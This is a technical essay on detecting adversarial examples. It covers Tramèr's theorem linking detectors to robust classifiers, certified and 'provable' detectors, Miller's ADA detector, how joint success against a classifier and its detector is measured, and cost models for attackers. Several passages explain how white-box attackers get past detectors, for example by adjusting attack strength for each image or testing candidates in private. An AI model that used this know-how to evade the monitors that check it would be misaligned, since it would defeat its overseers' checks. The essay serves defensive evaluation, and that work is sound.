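| Yu | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Raghuram | MNIST, L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |

Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far better than the state of the art. That is true of nine of the twelve, which beat it by more than ten percentage points. The other three, Grosse, Feinman and Yu, lead by only four, seven and two points, but the detector figures are lower bounds, so the real gaps could be wider.

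Raghuram's MNIST result can't be right as a worst case. A distance of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often just submit a genuine digit of another class.

How suspicious the other results are depends on how they are interpreted. Most of the designers had tested fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case performance, and as such they are almost certainly too high. Designers who meant only to report performance against an attacker unaware of the detector don't need to retract their claims.

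A modest figure does not show that a detector works, either. Roth's detector passed Tramèr's comparison comfortably, but Tramèr's team had already broken it in 2020, along with twelve other defenses.

### The comparison with today's best classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 93.68 percent of clean images correctly and 73.71 percent under L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The classifier dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026.

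*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, as the most robust, with 75.28 percent. RobustBench also reports 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but lowers the figure to 73.10 percent because of a stronger attack that uses a smooth substitute for the modification. The record is therefore 73.71 percent, and a better attack could lower that too.

By Tramèr's theorem, any CIFAR-10 detector with a robust accuracy above 73.7 percent at 16/255 implies a new record in robust classification. Suppose a system mislabels 5 percent of clean images, flags another 5 percent of legitimate images and misses 10 percent of attacks at that distance. Its robust accuracy would be at least 80 percent, six points above that threshold, even though the individual error rates look unremarkable.

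The right comparison for detectors tested at 8/255 is with classifiers at 4/255, but RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at that distance. The record classifier's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.7 percent at 8/255 and its 93.7 percent on clean images. A claim that a detector reaches 90 percent at 8/255 is therefore harder to dismiss now than it was in 2022. A claim of 95 percent would still exceed this classifier's accuracy on clean images.

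From the record, we can also roughly estimate how many false alarms a detector built from a classifier would raise. The record classifier labels about 20 percent of clean images correctly but mislabels them after some change of up to 8/255 (93.68 minus 73.71). The converse construction would reject all of these. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack would still raise about 2,000 false alarms per attack.

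Robust classifiers are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers that RobustBench lists at 8/255 with the best ordinary classifier, which has an accuracy of 99.5 percent. All 98 did worse on clean images, by 12 points on average. Attaching a detector with few false alarms and high robustness to an ordinary classifier would avoid this loss. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem keeps the accuracy of the system it came from, so such a detector would imply a robust classifier that also avoids the loss, which none of the 98 does.

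### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr's result does not prove that robust detection is impossible. People recognize images despite small changes, so robust classifiers presumably exist. If they do, then robust detectors also exist, by the converse of that result.

The theorem also does not account for computing time. At a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so the search region can hold 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Searching it by gradient descent would be faster but might miss the accepted image.

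Tramèr doubts that a detector's results can be defended by attributing the implied classifier's robustness to its infeasible search, because robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarially trained networks can correctly classify every attacked training image in CIFAR-10 but do much worse on new images. His construction uses no training data beyond what the detector used, and it uses unlimited computation only when classifying an input. He admits that nobody knows whether computation at that stage could make a classifier more robust.

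Later progress has blurred his distinction between data and computation. The record classifier was trained on 300 million synthetic images, yet RobustBench lists it as using no extra data. Its designers had partly replaced collecting new photographs with computation. But they used that computation for training, so their success doesn't show that a long search during classification would help.

There are also artificial tasks with a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Such a task could still have an efficient detector, because by the theorem the detector would imply only a slow classifier.

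Finally, the proof assumes a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Attackers who put a printed patch on an object are usually limited in the size of the patch, which doesn't define such a distance. Two patches in opposite corners of an image can each be within the limit, but together they don't form a single patch of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

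### Certified detection

For some classifiers, a separate calculation can prove that the label stays the same within a given distance of an input. A detector can run this calculation on each input and reject any input for which it finds no proof, which gives a fast version of the converse construction. The calculation sometimes misses a proof that exists, so the detector rejects more legitimate images than necessary. But its guarantee holds against every attack within the distance limit, including attacks by someone who knows the whole system.

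Tramèr compares a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10.

| L∞ limit | Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | not given |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | not given | 32% |

The detector's accuracy at each limit is within two points of the classifier's at half that limit, as one would expect from the theorem. When both have the same limit of 8/255, the option to reject adds only four points. Tramèr warns that the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation would certainly help with certification by making it possible to check every image in the region.

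Carlini and Wagner called for a detector that no informed attacker can evade. This one meets that demand, but only for about a third of the images and within a stated limit.

### A claim of provable detection

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Manohar Kaul and colleagues at Fujitsu Research claim the first guarantees for when detection must succeed. Their detector compares two representations of an image. The first is the activity in the classifier's inner layers. The detector makes the second by scaling each colour value up to a whole number and rounding it to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit. At two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. An attack should disturb the two representations differently, so the detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in each, measures how much the two patterns of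 distances differ, and flags the image if the difference is unusual.

The central theorem states that, with high probability, the mismatch for an attacked image differs from the mismatch for a clean one by at least a margin τ. But τ is the largest of two bounds and zero, so the theorem guarantees no separation if neither bound is positive. The bound for attacked images requires the gap between a nearer and a farther group of neighbours in the classifier's representation to be wider than the spread of the neighbours in the prime representation. Kaul's team measured a gap of 3.567 in one example. The bound assumes such a gap and does not establish that every attack must leave one.

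Their other assumptions are also hard to reconcile with an intelligent attacker. They assume an upper limit on how far, on average, an attack moves the image in the classifier's representation, and say that τ then grows with attack strength. But an upper limit alone cannot show that an attack moves the image far enough to be noticed. One supporting theorem assumes conditions under which the image keeps the same nearest neighbours, although the detector is supposed to work because attacks push images towards another class. Kaul's team acknowledge that the guarantees depend on explicit assumptions and hold only locally.

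The results from Kaul's team don't cover a white-box attacker. The team describe their two adaptive attacks as white-box, but the attacker doesn't know the secret bits and so has only limited knowledge. Against these attacks, the detector's accuracy was between 84 and 90 percent on three datasets. The theory bounds the spread of clean neighbours in the prime representation, with high probability over a random draw of the bits, for an image chosen beforehand. The bound therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sees the bits and then chooses the image. Keeping a key secret is normal in cryptography, so the design is not unreasonable, but its promise depends on the bits staying secret.

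### Flagging an answer or replacing it

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation, in which the defender can correct the model's answer as well as flag an input. The paper describes a three-move game. The defender trains a model and gives it to the attacker, keeping some information private. The attacker, who has limited computing power, sends back a batch of inputs of any kind, with no limit on distance. The defender then responds.

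In defense by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag a batch of inputs. The defense succeeds if it rarely flags ordinary inputs and if, with high probability, either nearly all of the model's answers are correct or the defender flags the batch. In defense by mitigation, the defender may also compute new answers, and the same condition then applies to those answers instead of the model's. Because the defender can still flag the batch, mitigation is a weaker requirement than robust classification.

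For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defense that detects attacks can be turned into one that mitigates them, and vice versa, without much extra data or computing time. A defender who can detect attacks can return the model's own answers along with the detector's flag. A defender who can mitigate them can compute new answers and raise the flag when many of them differ from the model's. Each input has only one right label, so if the new answers are nearly all right, frequent disagreement means the model is often wrong. Unlike Tramèr's, this conversion is efficient, but it doesn't turn a detector into a classifier that must always answer.

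The argument fails for models that generate text or images, because two different answers can both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that several cryptographic tools are secure. Each question has a difficulty level, and every correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back as new questions until the model fails, which takes about √K rounds. Encryption hides the level, so the defender cannot distinguish the resulting question from an ordinary one and flag it. But a defender who draws about √K fresh examples, or roughly a thousand for a model trained on a million, can learn enough to answer it.

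In this task, computation done after the attack arrives makes up for a weakness in the trained model. The same idea has worked less well in defenses for real image classifiers. A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper cites a 2022 study in which Croce and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on defenses that do extra computation on each input. All the defenses were slower than ordinary robust classifiers, and none was more robust. That fits Tramèr's guess that a slow classifier would be no easier to make robust than a fast one.

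## Success against classifier and detector together

An attack on a system with a detector has to fool the classifier and also avoid detection, and progress on one may set back the other. A larger change to a photograph of a cat makes the classifier more likely to answer "dog", but may also make the tampering easier to detect. In their 2019 survey, Miller and colleagues base much of their case for a softer standard on this tradeoff. They expect that with a good detector, beyond some point, a stronger attack will succeed less often.

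### The effective success rate

The effective success rate at attack strength a is

S(a) = M(a) × (1 − D(a))

where M(a) is the share of attempts that fool the classifier, and D(a) is the share of those successful attempts that the detector flags. Papers often give only one of the two factors, and one alone can mislead. In one experiment by Miller's group, the weakest version of an attack was hard to detect, with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.71. But it also fooled the classifier only 31 percent of the time, so its effective success rate could not exceed 31 percent.

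S(a) also depends on the detector's threshold, so any value of it needs a false positive rate beside it.

The choice of images also affects M(a). Researchers usually attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, because the others need no attack. Miller and colleagues point out that a real attacker who intercepts someone else's image may not know its true label. If the classifier is wrong on one image in ten, changing its answer will sometimes correct a mistake, so M(a) would be lower than in the laboratory.

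### Why a stronger attack might succeed less often

Biggio and Roli call a plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve. Miller and colleagues object that such curves leave out the detector. A larger change to an image is more likely to push it across a decision boundary, but also more likely to make it an outlier. Because M(a) and D(a) both rise, S(a) can peak at an intermediate strength.

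One of their examples is an attack on MNIST that turns a few dark pixels white. An ordinary handwritten digit is usually a single connected white region, while an attacked one has stray white specks around it. A detector that only counts the white regions achieves an area under the curve of 0.97. Changing more pixels makes the classifier err more often but also makes the attack easier to detect.

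The pattern does not appear with every attack. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), which introduced the detector used in the survey, tested three attacks. Stronger versions of the white-pixel attack and of Carlini and Wagner's attack tended to fool the classifier more often but were also easier to detect. A gradient attack related to the one used on the panda showed no clear trend in either respect. Miller's group suggest that the setting they varied, the size of each gradient step, only weakly controls how far the attack moves an image.

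According to the survey, Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be changed as little as possible, because an attacker wants the classifier to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Miller and colleagues reply that this advice works only against a weak detector, one that relies on the classifier's confidence. They say the attacker has to keep the change small against a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the network, even if no person will see the image.

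### How the ADA detector works

Their own detector, ADA ("anomaly detection of attacks"), needs no examples of attacks. It relies on the idea that when the classifier mistakes a slightly altered image of a cat for a dog, the activity inside the network should still be too typical of cats and not typical enough of dogs.

1. The designers run the training images of each class through the finished classifier and record the activity in a hidden layer. For each class c, they fit a probability density f(z|c), which is high where activity z is common for that class.
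2. For a new image, the detector takes the classifier's answer, say "dog", and looks for the likely source class. This is the class other than "dog" under which the image's activity has the highest density, say "cat".
3. It rescales the two densities so that they add up to 1. The result, P, is the probability of each class as judged from the hidden activity.
4. It takes the classifier's own probabilities for the same two classes and rescales them in the same way. This gives Q.
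5. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: Σ P log(P/Q), summed over the two classes. If the result exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the image.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 95 percent and "cat" 5 percent. If the hidden activity gives 97 and 3 percent, the divergence is about 0.005. If it gives 20 and 80 percent, the divergence is about 1.9. This single number therefore reflects both too little resemblance to dogs and too much resemblance to cats.

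Miller and colleagues then refine the detector so that it measures the divergence at more than one layer and takes the largest value. It averages over all candidate source classes, weighted by their probability, instead of choosing one. It also divides each divergence by how often the classifier normally confuses the two classes, because a rare mix-up is more suspicious than a common one.

The final version of the detector models each pair of units in a layer separately instead of modeling the whole layer at once. A layer of 400 units has 79,800 pairs. An attack that disturbs only a few units may go unnoticed in a model of the whole layer but stand out in the pairs that contain those units. The detector gives more weight to pairs with strong connections to the next layer.

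When Carlini and Wagner's attack targeted only the classifier, the final version of ADA caught 81 percent of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 12 percent. In the 2017 study, the best version of Metzen's detector caught the same share at a false positive rate of 28 percent. At that rate, ADA caught 96 percent. These are good results for a detector trained without adversarial examples, but most uses couldn't tolerate rejecting about one legitimate image in eight.

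### The CIFAR-10 results

In their survey, Miller and colleagues plot S(a) for the same attack when the attacker is unaware of ADA, and the curve peaks at about 13 percent. The 2017 paper reports a higher success rate against ADA for such an attacker, 19 percent, which is the share left undetected at the 12 percent false positive rate. A curve that peaks at 13 percent cannot include that result, so the survey probably used a stricter threshold or a different version of the detector.

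The white-box result comes from the last experiment in the 2017 paper. Miller and colleagues set the false positive rate to 14 percent and gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the detector and the threshold. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that minimizes

‖δ‖₂ + c · (f(x + δ) + g(x + δ))

The first term is the L2 size of the change. The penalty f stays positive until the image fools the classifier, g stays positive while the detector flags the image, and c sets their weight. The search goes through the image one pixel and one colour at a time, shifting each value by 0.05 and keeping the shift if the total falls. It stops when two passes in a row bring almost no improvement.

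At an L2 distance of 2.5, fewer than 40 percent of attempts fooled the classifier, and more than 40 percent of those also evaded the detector. If both figures were close to 40 percent, S(a), the share of attempts that beat both, was about 16 percent. S(a) peaked at about 25 percent, at a distance of roughly 2.9.

The survey concludes from this peak that ADA caught roughly 75 percent of the images that fooled the classifier. That follows only if nearly every attempt at a distance of 2.9 fooled the classifier, which the survey says happened. But M(a), the share of attempts that fooled the classifier, was below 40 percent at 2.5, so it would have had to rise to nearly 100 percent while the distance grew by only 0.4. The share caught is 1 − 0.25/M(a), so if 60 percent of attempts fooled the classifier, ADA caught only 58 percent of them. The 25 percent of attempts that fooled both classifier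 and detector is the better figure to quote because it does not depend on M(a).

Knowledge of the detector raised the attacker's success rate from 19 to 25 percent in the 2017 paper, or from 13 percent if we use the survey's lower starting point. Miller and his co-authors rightly call the increase from 19 to 25 percent modest, but the white-box test also had a slightly higher false positive rate, which should have helped the defender.

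The survey also compares ADA with a classifier trained to resist attacks. The robust classifier's accuracy drops below 50 percent at L2 distances above 4, where ADA still catches most attacks. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that a detector is needed. But the comparison is unequal because the robust classifier faced an attacker who knew its parameters, while ADA faced one who did not know it existed.

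### What the peak means for an attacker who can choose

An attacker who may change an image by up to b can also change it by less, and will do so if a smaller change works better. The attacker's best success rate under the limit b is therefore the maximum of S(a) over all a up to b. The table uses invented figures to show how this maximum can differ from S(b).

| Attack strength | Fool the classifier | Of those, undetected | S(a) | Best rate up to this strength |
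|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 99% | 10% | 9.9% | 30% |

S(a) falls after strength 2, but the last column never falls, because raising the limit either helps the attacker or makes no difference. The useful part of Miller's argument is therefore the height of the peak. Without a detector, the attacker's success would rise towards 100 percent, but here it levels off at 30 percent.

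Even the last column is too low for an attacker who can adjust the strength for each image. Suppose that half of all images yield an undetected attack only at strength 2 and the other half only at strength 3. S(a) is then 50 percent at both strengths, but an attacker who chooses separately for each image succeeds every time. Let R(b) be the share of images for which some change of size b or less fools the classifier and passes the detector. Then

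R(b) ≥ max S(a) for a ≤ b ≥ S(b)

where the two inequalities compare neighbouring terms. A white-box attacker can aim for R(b), because anyone who has the classifier, the detector and the threshold can test every candidate privately before submitting one. The 25 percent peak for ADA is an average over images at one strength, so the same attack with the strength adjusted for each image would have done at least as well. The averaged curve does not show how much better.

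Tramèr's team used this freedom to break the detector by Yu and colleagues. They adjusted how far past the decision boundary they pushed each image. With a single distance for every image, many would have failed one check or the other.

R(b) also connects the effective success rate with Tramèr's theorem. Apart from images on which the system already fails without an attack, R(b) equals 100 percent minus his robust accuracy with detection. Robust accuracy with detection covers every change within the limit, so it already includes attacks that use a smaller change.

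The peak matters more for an attacker who does not know about the detector, because they cannot test candidates against it to find the best strength. If they make a large change to be sure of fooling the classifier, they may succeed much less than 13 percent of the time. An attacker who suspects a detector might keep the changes small, but would still be guessing at the best strength.

The argument fails for the white-box attacker when the limit is large enough, because the attacker can submit a genuine picture from another class. ADA accepts 86 percent of legitimate images at the threshold used in the white-box test, and the attacker can pick one of those. R(b) must therefore eventually reach 100 percent. The curve from Miller's experiment falls after 2.9, but it shows only how one kind of search performed as its changes grew.

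This also weakens the claim that a detector forces attackers to make small changes, because replacing the whole image is a large change that the detector accepts. The attacker's purpose usually rules out such a replacement. A malware author needs the altered program to keep working, and someone who sticks a label on a road sign cannot replace the sign with a different scene.

### How hard the white-box attack pressed

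The same people designed the detector and ran these attacks. A weak search for adversarial examples can make a detector look better than it is, even if no one intends it to. Two features of the experiment suggest that this search was weak.

The first is that it fooled the classifier in fewer than 40 percent of attempts at a distance of 2.5. Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 had needed an average distance of only 0.227, even with Metzen's detector in place. The networks differ, and the two groups may have scaled pixel values differently, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap.

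The second feature, the step size, is a likely reason. A search with steps of 0.05 can change only about 20 of an image's 3,072 values before it reaches a distance of 0.227, so it cannot make the many tiny, coordinated changes that neural networks are most sensitive to. It also tests each change separately, so it rejects any change that would help only in combination with others.

The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Miller and colleagues write that they attacked only images the classifier had labelled correctly. At 89.47 percent accuracy on 10,000 test images, there should be 8,947 such images, but they report 9,920 successful examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They may have included images the classifier had mislabelled, which would make the success rates harder to interpret.

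Tramèr's comparison with robust classifiers supports the same conclusion, although the 75 percent robust accuracy used for ADA may be generous. The 14 percent false positive rate, the 25 percent attack success rate and the classifier's 10.5 percent error rate add up to at most 49.5 percent failures, so robust accuracy is at least about 50 percent. That is still well above the 30 percent that the best robust classifier achieves at half the distance. The more likely explanation for this gap is that a better attack on ADA would succeed much more often than one time in four.

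Biggio and Roli hold that a white-box test gives an empirical upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. This is true only if the attack is close to the best possible one. Otherwise, the measured rate is a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve. The 25 percent for ADA is best read as a lower bound.

### Joint success in recent work

Some recent studies report joint success under other names. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, uses a "corrected fooling ratio", which counts an adversarial example only if the detector misses it. Adversarial examples made for one trained classifier, when tested on that classifier and the others, succeeded about 70 percent of the time on average. With a detector, the ratio fell to between 5 and 8 percent, lower than with adversarial training. None of the attacks took the detector into account, so these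 figures are comparable to the 13 percent for ADA, not the 25 percent.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) tests a detector against attackers who take it into account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to label attacked images correctly. The detector rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. Each class has its own probability threshold, set so that the detector rejects about 5 percent of legitimate images.

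The verifier trains on images designed to fool both networks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far make these images with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. They also adjust the images so that they produce internal activity similar to the "signature" of the attacker's target class.

Each test uses 1,000 images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The bypass rate, 1 − D(a), is the share of these that the detector accepts. S(a) is the bypass rate multiplied by M(a). M(a) was between 96.4 and about 100 percent, so S(a) is nearly equal to the bypass rate here. The table gives the bypass rates for three image collections. The last column covers four older kinds of detector, each tested against a PGD attack aimed at its own score.

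| Dataset | Verifier, PGD (L∞ 8/255) | Verifier, Carlini–Wagner type (L2 3.0) | Older detectors, PGD (L∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 98–100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% | about 100% |

Under PGD, the verifier stopped more than 40 percent of informed attacks, while the older detectors stopped almost none. This advantage came from training against adaptive attacks. In a CIFAR-10 run without that training, the bypass rate rose from 54 to 99.8 percent. The signatures made detection slightly worse. Removing them lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57 to 51 percent, but also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

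The L2 results show that S(a) depends heavily on the type of change. The verifier had trained only on L∞ attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it let nearly every L2 attack through. The L2 attacker could also make larger changes overall, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only about 1.7. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same L∞ change has an L2 length of about 5.2. An L2 limit of 3.0 is then tighter than the L∞ limit, which may be why the ranking reverses in the table's last row.

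The effective success rate also depends on the verifier's threshold. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false positive rate, the verifier caught 21.5 percent of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, so the effective success rate would be close to 78 percent.

A robust classifier can keep the effective success rate below 57 percent without a detector, so that rate is an improvement only over weaker defenses. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies about 26 percent of images under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255, including those it gets wrong without an attack. However, it took far more compute to train than the two small networks in *Learning to Verify*, so this comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

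### Comparing defenses on the same malware

When researchers compare several detectors, each has its own threshold and catches a different set of attacks to begin with. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) addresses this problem in a comparison of nine models that classify Windows programs as malicious or harmless and are retrained every month to keep up with new malware. Each detector is itself the classifier, so an attacker has only one decision to change, and the tension behind Miller's peak does not arise.

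Li's team set each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate, at 0.5, 1 and 2 percent in turn. They then attacked only malware that all nine models already detected. Otherwise, a model that detected only the most obvious malware would have had an easier test than one that also detected the difficult cases. The shared sets contained between 54 and 541 programs, depending on the month and the threshold.

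The white-box attack was 20-step PGD, applied to an image that represents the program. The table shows the undefended model and the version of adversarial training that resisted the attack best. The last two columns give estimates, calculated from the others, of the share of all malware that gets through, including what the model misses even without an attack.

| Model | Malware caught, no attack | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | All malware missed at 2/255 | All malware missed at 8/255 |
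|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 67% | 3.2% | 76% | 36% | 84% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 58% | 1.2% | 12% | 43% | 49% |

Training at 2/255 reduced the attacker's success rate at that strength from 100 to 3.2 percent, but attacks at 8/255 still succeeded 76 percent of the time. Training at 8/255 worked much better against the larger attacks, but it also made the model miss more ordinary malware, so it does worse overall if attackers stay at 2/255. Testing at only one attack strength would have hidden this tradeoff.

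The estimates in the last two columns are probably too favourable to the defender. They assume the attack works equally well on all the malware a model catches, but the shared set contains the malware that every model recognized, which should be the hardest to disguise.

Counting the malware that models miss without an attack can even reverse their ranking. Li and colleagues also tried MalGuise, an attack that rewrites real programs while keeping them functional and needs only the model's score for each attempt. It succeeded against 13 percent of the shared malware on the undefended model and 3.2 percent on the model that had trained most heavily against it. But the second model caught only 31 percent of malware without an attack, so by the same calculation it would miss about 70 percent of all malware under attack, compared with 39 percent for the undefended model. A model with a lighter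 version of the training, on which the attack succeeded 5.1 percent of the time, would miss about 34 percent.

Training on one attack did not protect models against the other. PGD still succeeded every time against the models trained on MalGuise, and the models trained on PGD were overall no better against MalGuise than the undefended model. PGD can alter every pixel of the image that represents a program, even if no working program could produce the resulting image, while MalGuise makes a few local changes to the program itself. A low white-box success rate for PGD is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will withstand malware that still has to run.

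## What raising the attacker's cost means

Miller and colleagues concede that their detector, ADA, does not defeat an attacker who knows how it works, because about a quarter of that attacker's attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection. They argue that ADA still increases the work factor, the effort needed for one successful attack. But even a large relative increase can be trivial if success took very little effort to begin with.

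The idea of attacker cost is older than research on adversarial examples. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, advise designers to compare the cost of getting around a protection, called its work factor, with the resources of a likely attacker. Two of their points apply to detectors. The first is that the work factor depends on how the attacker can test guesses. In their example, a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Trying them all takes 53 days if the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal and needs ten seconds per guess, but half a second on a computer that tests a million guesses per second. The second point is that nobody can calculate a work factor for many protections, because attackers defeat them by finding a mistake, not by trying every possibility.

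### What an attacker can spend

Computation, the machine time needed to search for an adversarial example, is the easiest cost to measure, and an attacker can buy more of it. Queries are inputs the attacker sends to the live system to see how it responds. Each one may incur a fee, and the defender can record it. Expert time goes into understanding a defense and designing an attack on it. The attacker also risks detection, which may mean losing an account, equipment or their freedom. Many papers add distortion, the size of the change to the input, although it is debatable whether it is a cost to the attacker at all.

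An attacker can often use less of one of these by using more of another. *Cost of Attack*, a slide from a security talk, makes this point about attacks on computer systems in general and includes "indifference to detection" among the attacker's resources. In its example, an outside auditor broke into a client's network. The auditor worked to find telephone lines that a modem answered, used special knowledge of a remote-control program to get in, and then worked on the passwords. The attack ended when it set off alarms. An intruder who did not care about alarms could have skipped some of the careful work.

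Attackers also differ in their resources. *Schneier on Security* reproduces a list of threats, based on work by a US Defense Science Board task force, that generally treats attackers with more funding, talent, time or organizational support as more dangerous. It adds that motivation can substitute for funding. A cost that stops a teenager may not deter an intelligence service, so anyone who claims that a defense raises the cost should specify for which attackers.

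### Finding a method and using it again

An attack requires expert time mostly when it is first developed. Tramèr's team had to work out how to break the detector by Yu and colleagues, but anyone who wants to repeat the attack only has to run it.

Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour needs 100 hours to find a way past a detector, and each use of the method then costs a tenth of a cent in computing time. A single attack costs about $10,000, but a million attacks cost 1.1 cents each. If the expert publishes the method, the next attacker pays only the tenth of a cent. The $10,000 is a serious obstacle to somebody with one target and a small budget, but it hardly protects a service that many people want to attack.

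An attacker may even need to do the computation only once. Researchers have found "universal" perturbations, single patterns of small changes that make a classifier fail on most images they are added to. Miller and colleagues expect ADA to catch these attacks easily, because a pattern that works on most images has to be larger than one designed for a single image, but they did not test this.

The defender can replace the detector so that attackers have to repeat the one-off work of breaking it. This helps only if a new detector takes less work to build than to break. "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) broke thirteen defenses without new techniques, which suggests that later breaks may take less work than the first.

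### Three seconds of computation

Miller and colleagues support their claim about computational effort with two timings. On a machine with two GTX 1080 graphics cards, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 0.72 seconds on average to produce a successful adversarial example from a CIFAR-10 image. ADA took 0.00114 seconds to check an image. They report a ratio of about 700, although 0.72 divided by 0.00114 is about 630.

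The ratio is a poor measure of how much work ADA adds for the attacker. The 0.72 seconds is the time to attack the classifier alone, so the attacker would spend it even if there were no detector. The ratio also compares one attack with one check, but the defender has to check every input. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the defender spends 11.4 seconds on checks for each attack, about 16 times as long as the attacker spends making it. The attacker spends more time than the defender only if more than about one input in 630 is an attack.

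The detector increases the attacker's work by making more attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At a 25 percent success rate, that is four attempts, or about 2.9 seconds if each takes no longer than before. Eleven attempts take about eight seconds and give a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

ADA has therefore quadrupled the work factor, but the attacker can still finish in three seconds. If a machine like this one costs a dollar an hour, a thousand successful attacks cost about 20 cents without the detector and 80 cents with it. "Four times as expensive" and "60 cents more per thousand" are both correct, but only the second helps an operator judge whether the detector will deter attackers.

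The 2.9 seconds is probably too low for the attack that produced the 25 percent figure. Miller's group do not report how long that attack took, but it changes the 3,072 values of an image one at a time and has to run both the classifier and the detector after each change. If running both takes as long as one ADA check, a single pass takes at least 3.5 seconds. Ten passes would take 35 seconds, and four such attempts a little over two minutes. That is nearly 200 times the original 0.72 seconds, but still little computing time. Much of the increase would come from the slow search, which a competent attacker could replace with a faster one.

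### When an attempt pays

A simple model shows when a lower success rate can deter somebody. Let V be the value of a success to the attacker, c the cost of one attempt, L the loss if the defender catches it, and p the chance of success. If the defender catches every attempt that fails, an attempt pays on average when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > 0

Dividing by p and rearranging gives

V > L × (1 − p)/p + c/p

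The right-hand side is the average cost of one success. With p at 25 percent, it is 3L + 4c, because a success takes four attempts on average, three of which fail. If L is zero, ADA deters only attackers who value a success at less than 4c, which is less than a tenth of a cent at a dollar an hour and 0.72 seconds per attempt.

The table shows how large L has to be to make attacks unprofitable, leaving out c.

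| Chance of success per attempt | Failures per success | Loss per failure at which attacks stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 times V |
| 50% | 1 | V |
| 25% | 3 | a third of V |
| 10% | 9 | a ninth of V |
| 1% | 99 | about a hundredth of V |

A detector can therefore be useful without being nearly perfect if the defender can punish failed attacks. Someone who presents a doctored passport photograph at a border may go to prison, so a 25 percent chance of success does not justify the risk. But a 1 percent chance may be good enough for someone who uploads a doctored image from a free account and would lose only that account if caught.

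But the defender can punish attackers severely only if the detector rarely flags honest users. Miller's group measured the 25 percent with ADA set to flag 14 percent of legitimate images. At that rate, an honest user who submits ten images has a 78 percent chance of at least one false alarm (assuming the alarms are independent), so a company couldn't close an account after one flag. A stricter threshold for flagging would let the defender impose a larger loss, raising L, but would also let more attacks through, raising p.

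The model also overstates the attacker's losses, because some failed attempts go unnoticed. If the classifier still labels the altered image correctly and the detector accepts it, the attacker loses only that attempt.

### Testing in private

A white-box attacker can avoid the risk of detection by testing candidates on their own copy of the system and submitting only one that passes. If the deployed system does not change and treats the candidate as the copy did, the submission succeeds every time.

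The term with L then drops out of the model, and an attack is worthwhile when V > c/p. The 25 percent becomes the share of candidates worth keeping rather than the chance that a submission succeeds, and the defender never sees the rest. This attacker resembles someone testing passwords on a fast computer. The detector's threshold, like the length of a password, is meant to make guessing hard, but it does little if each guess takes almost no effort.

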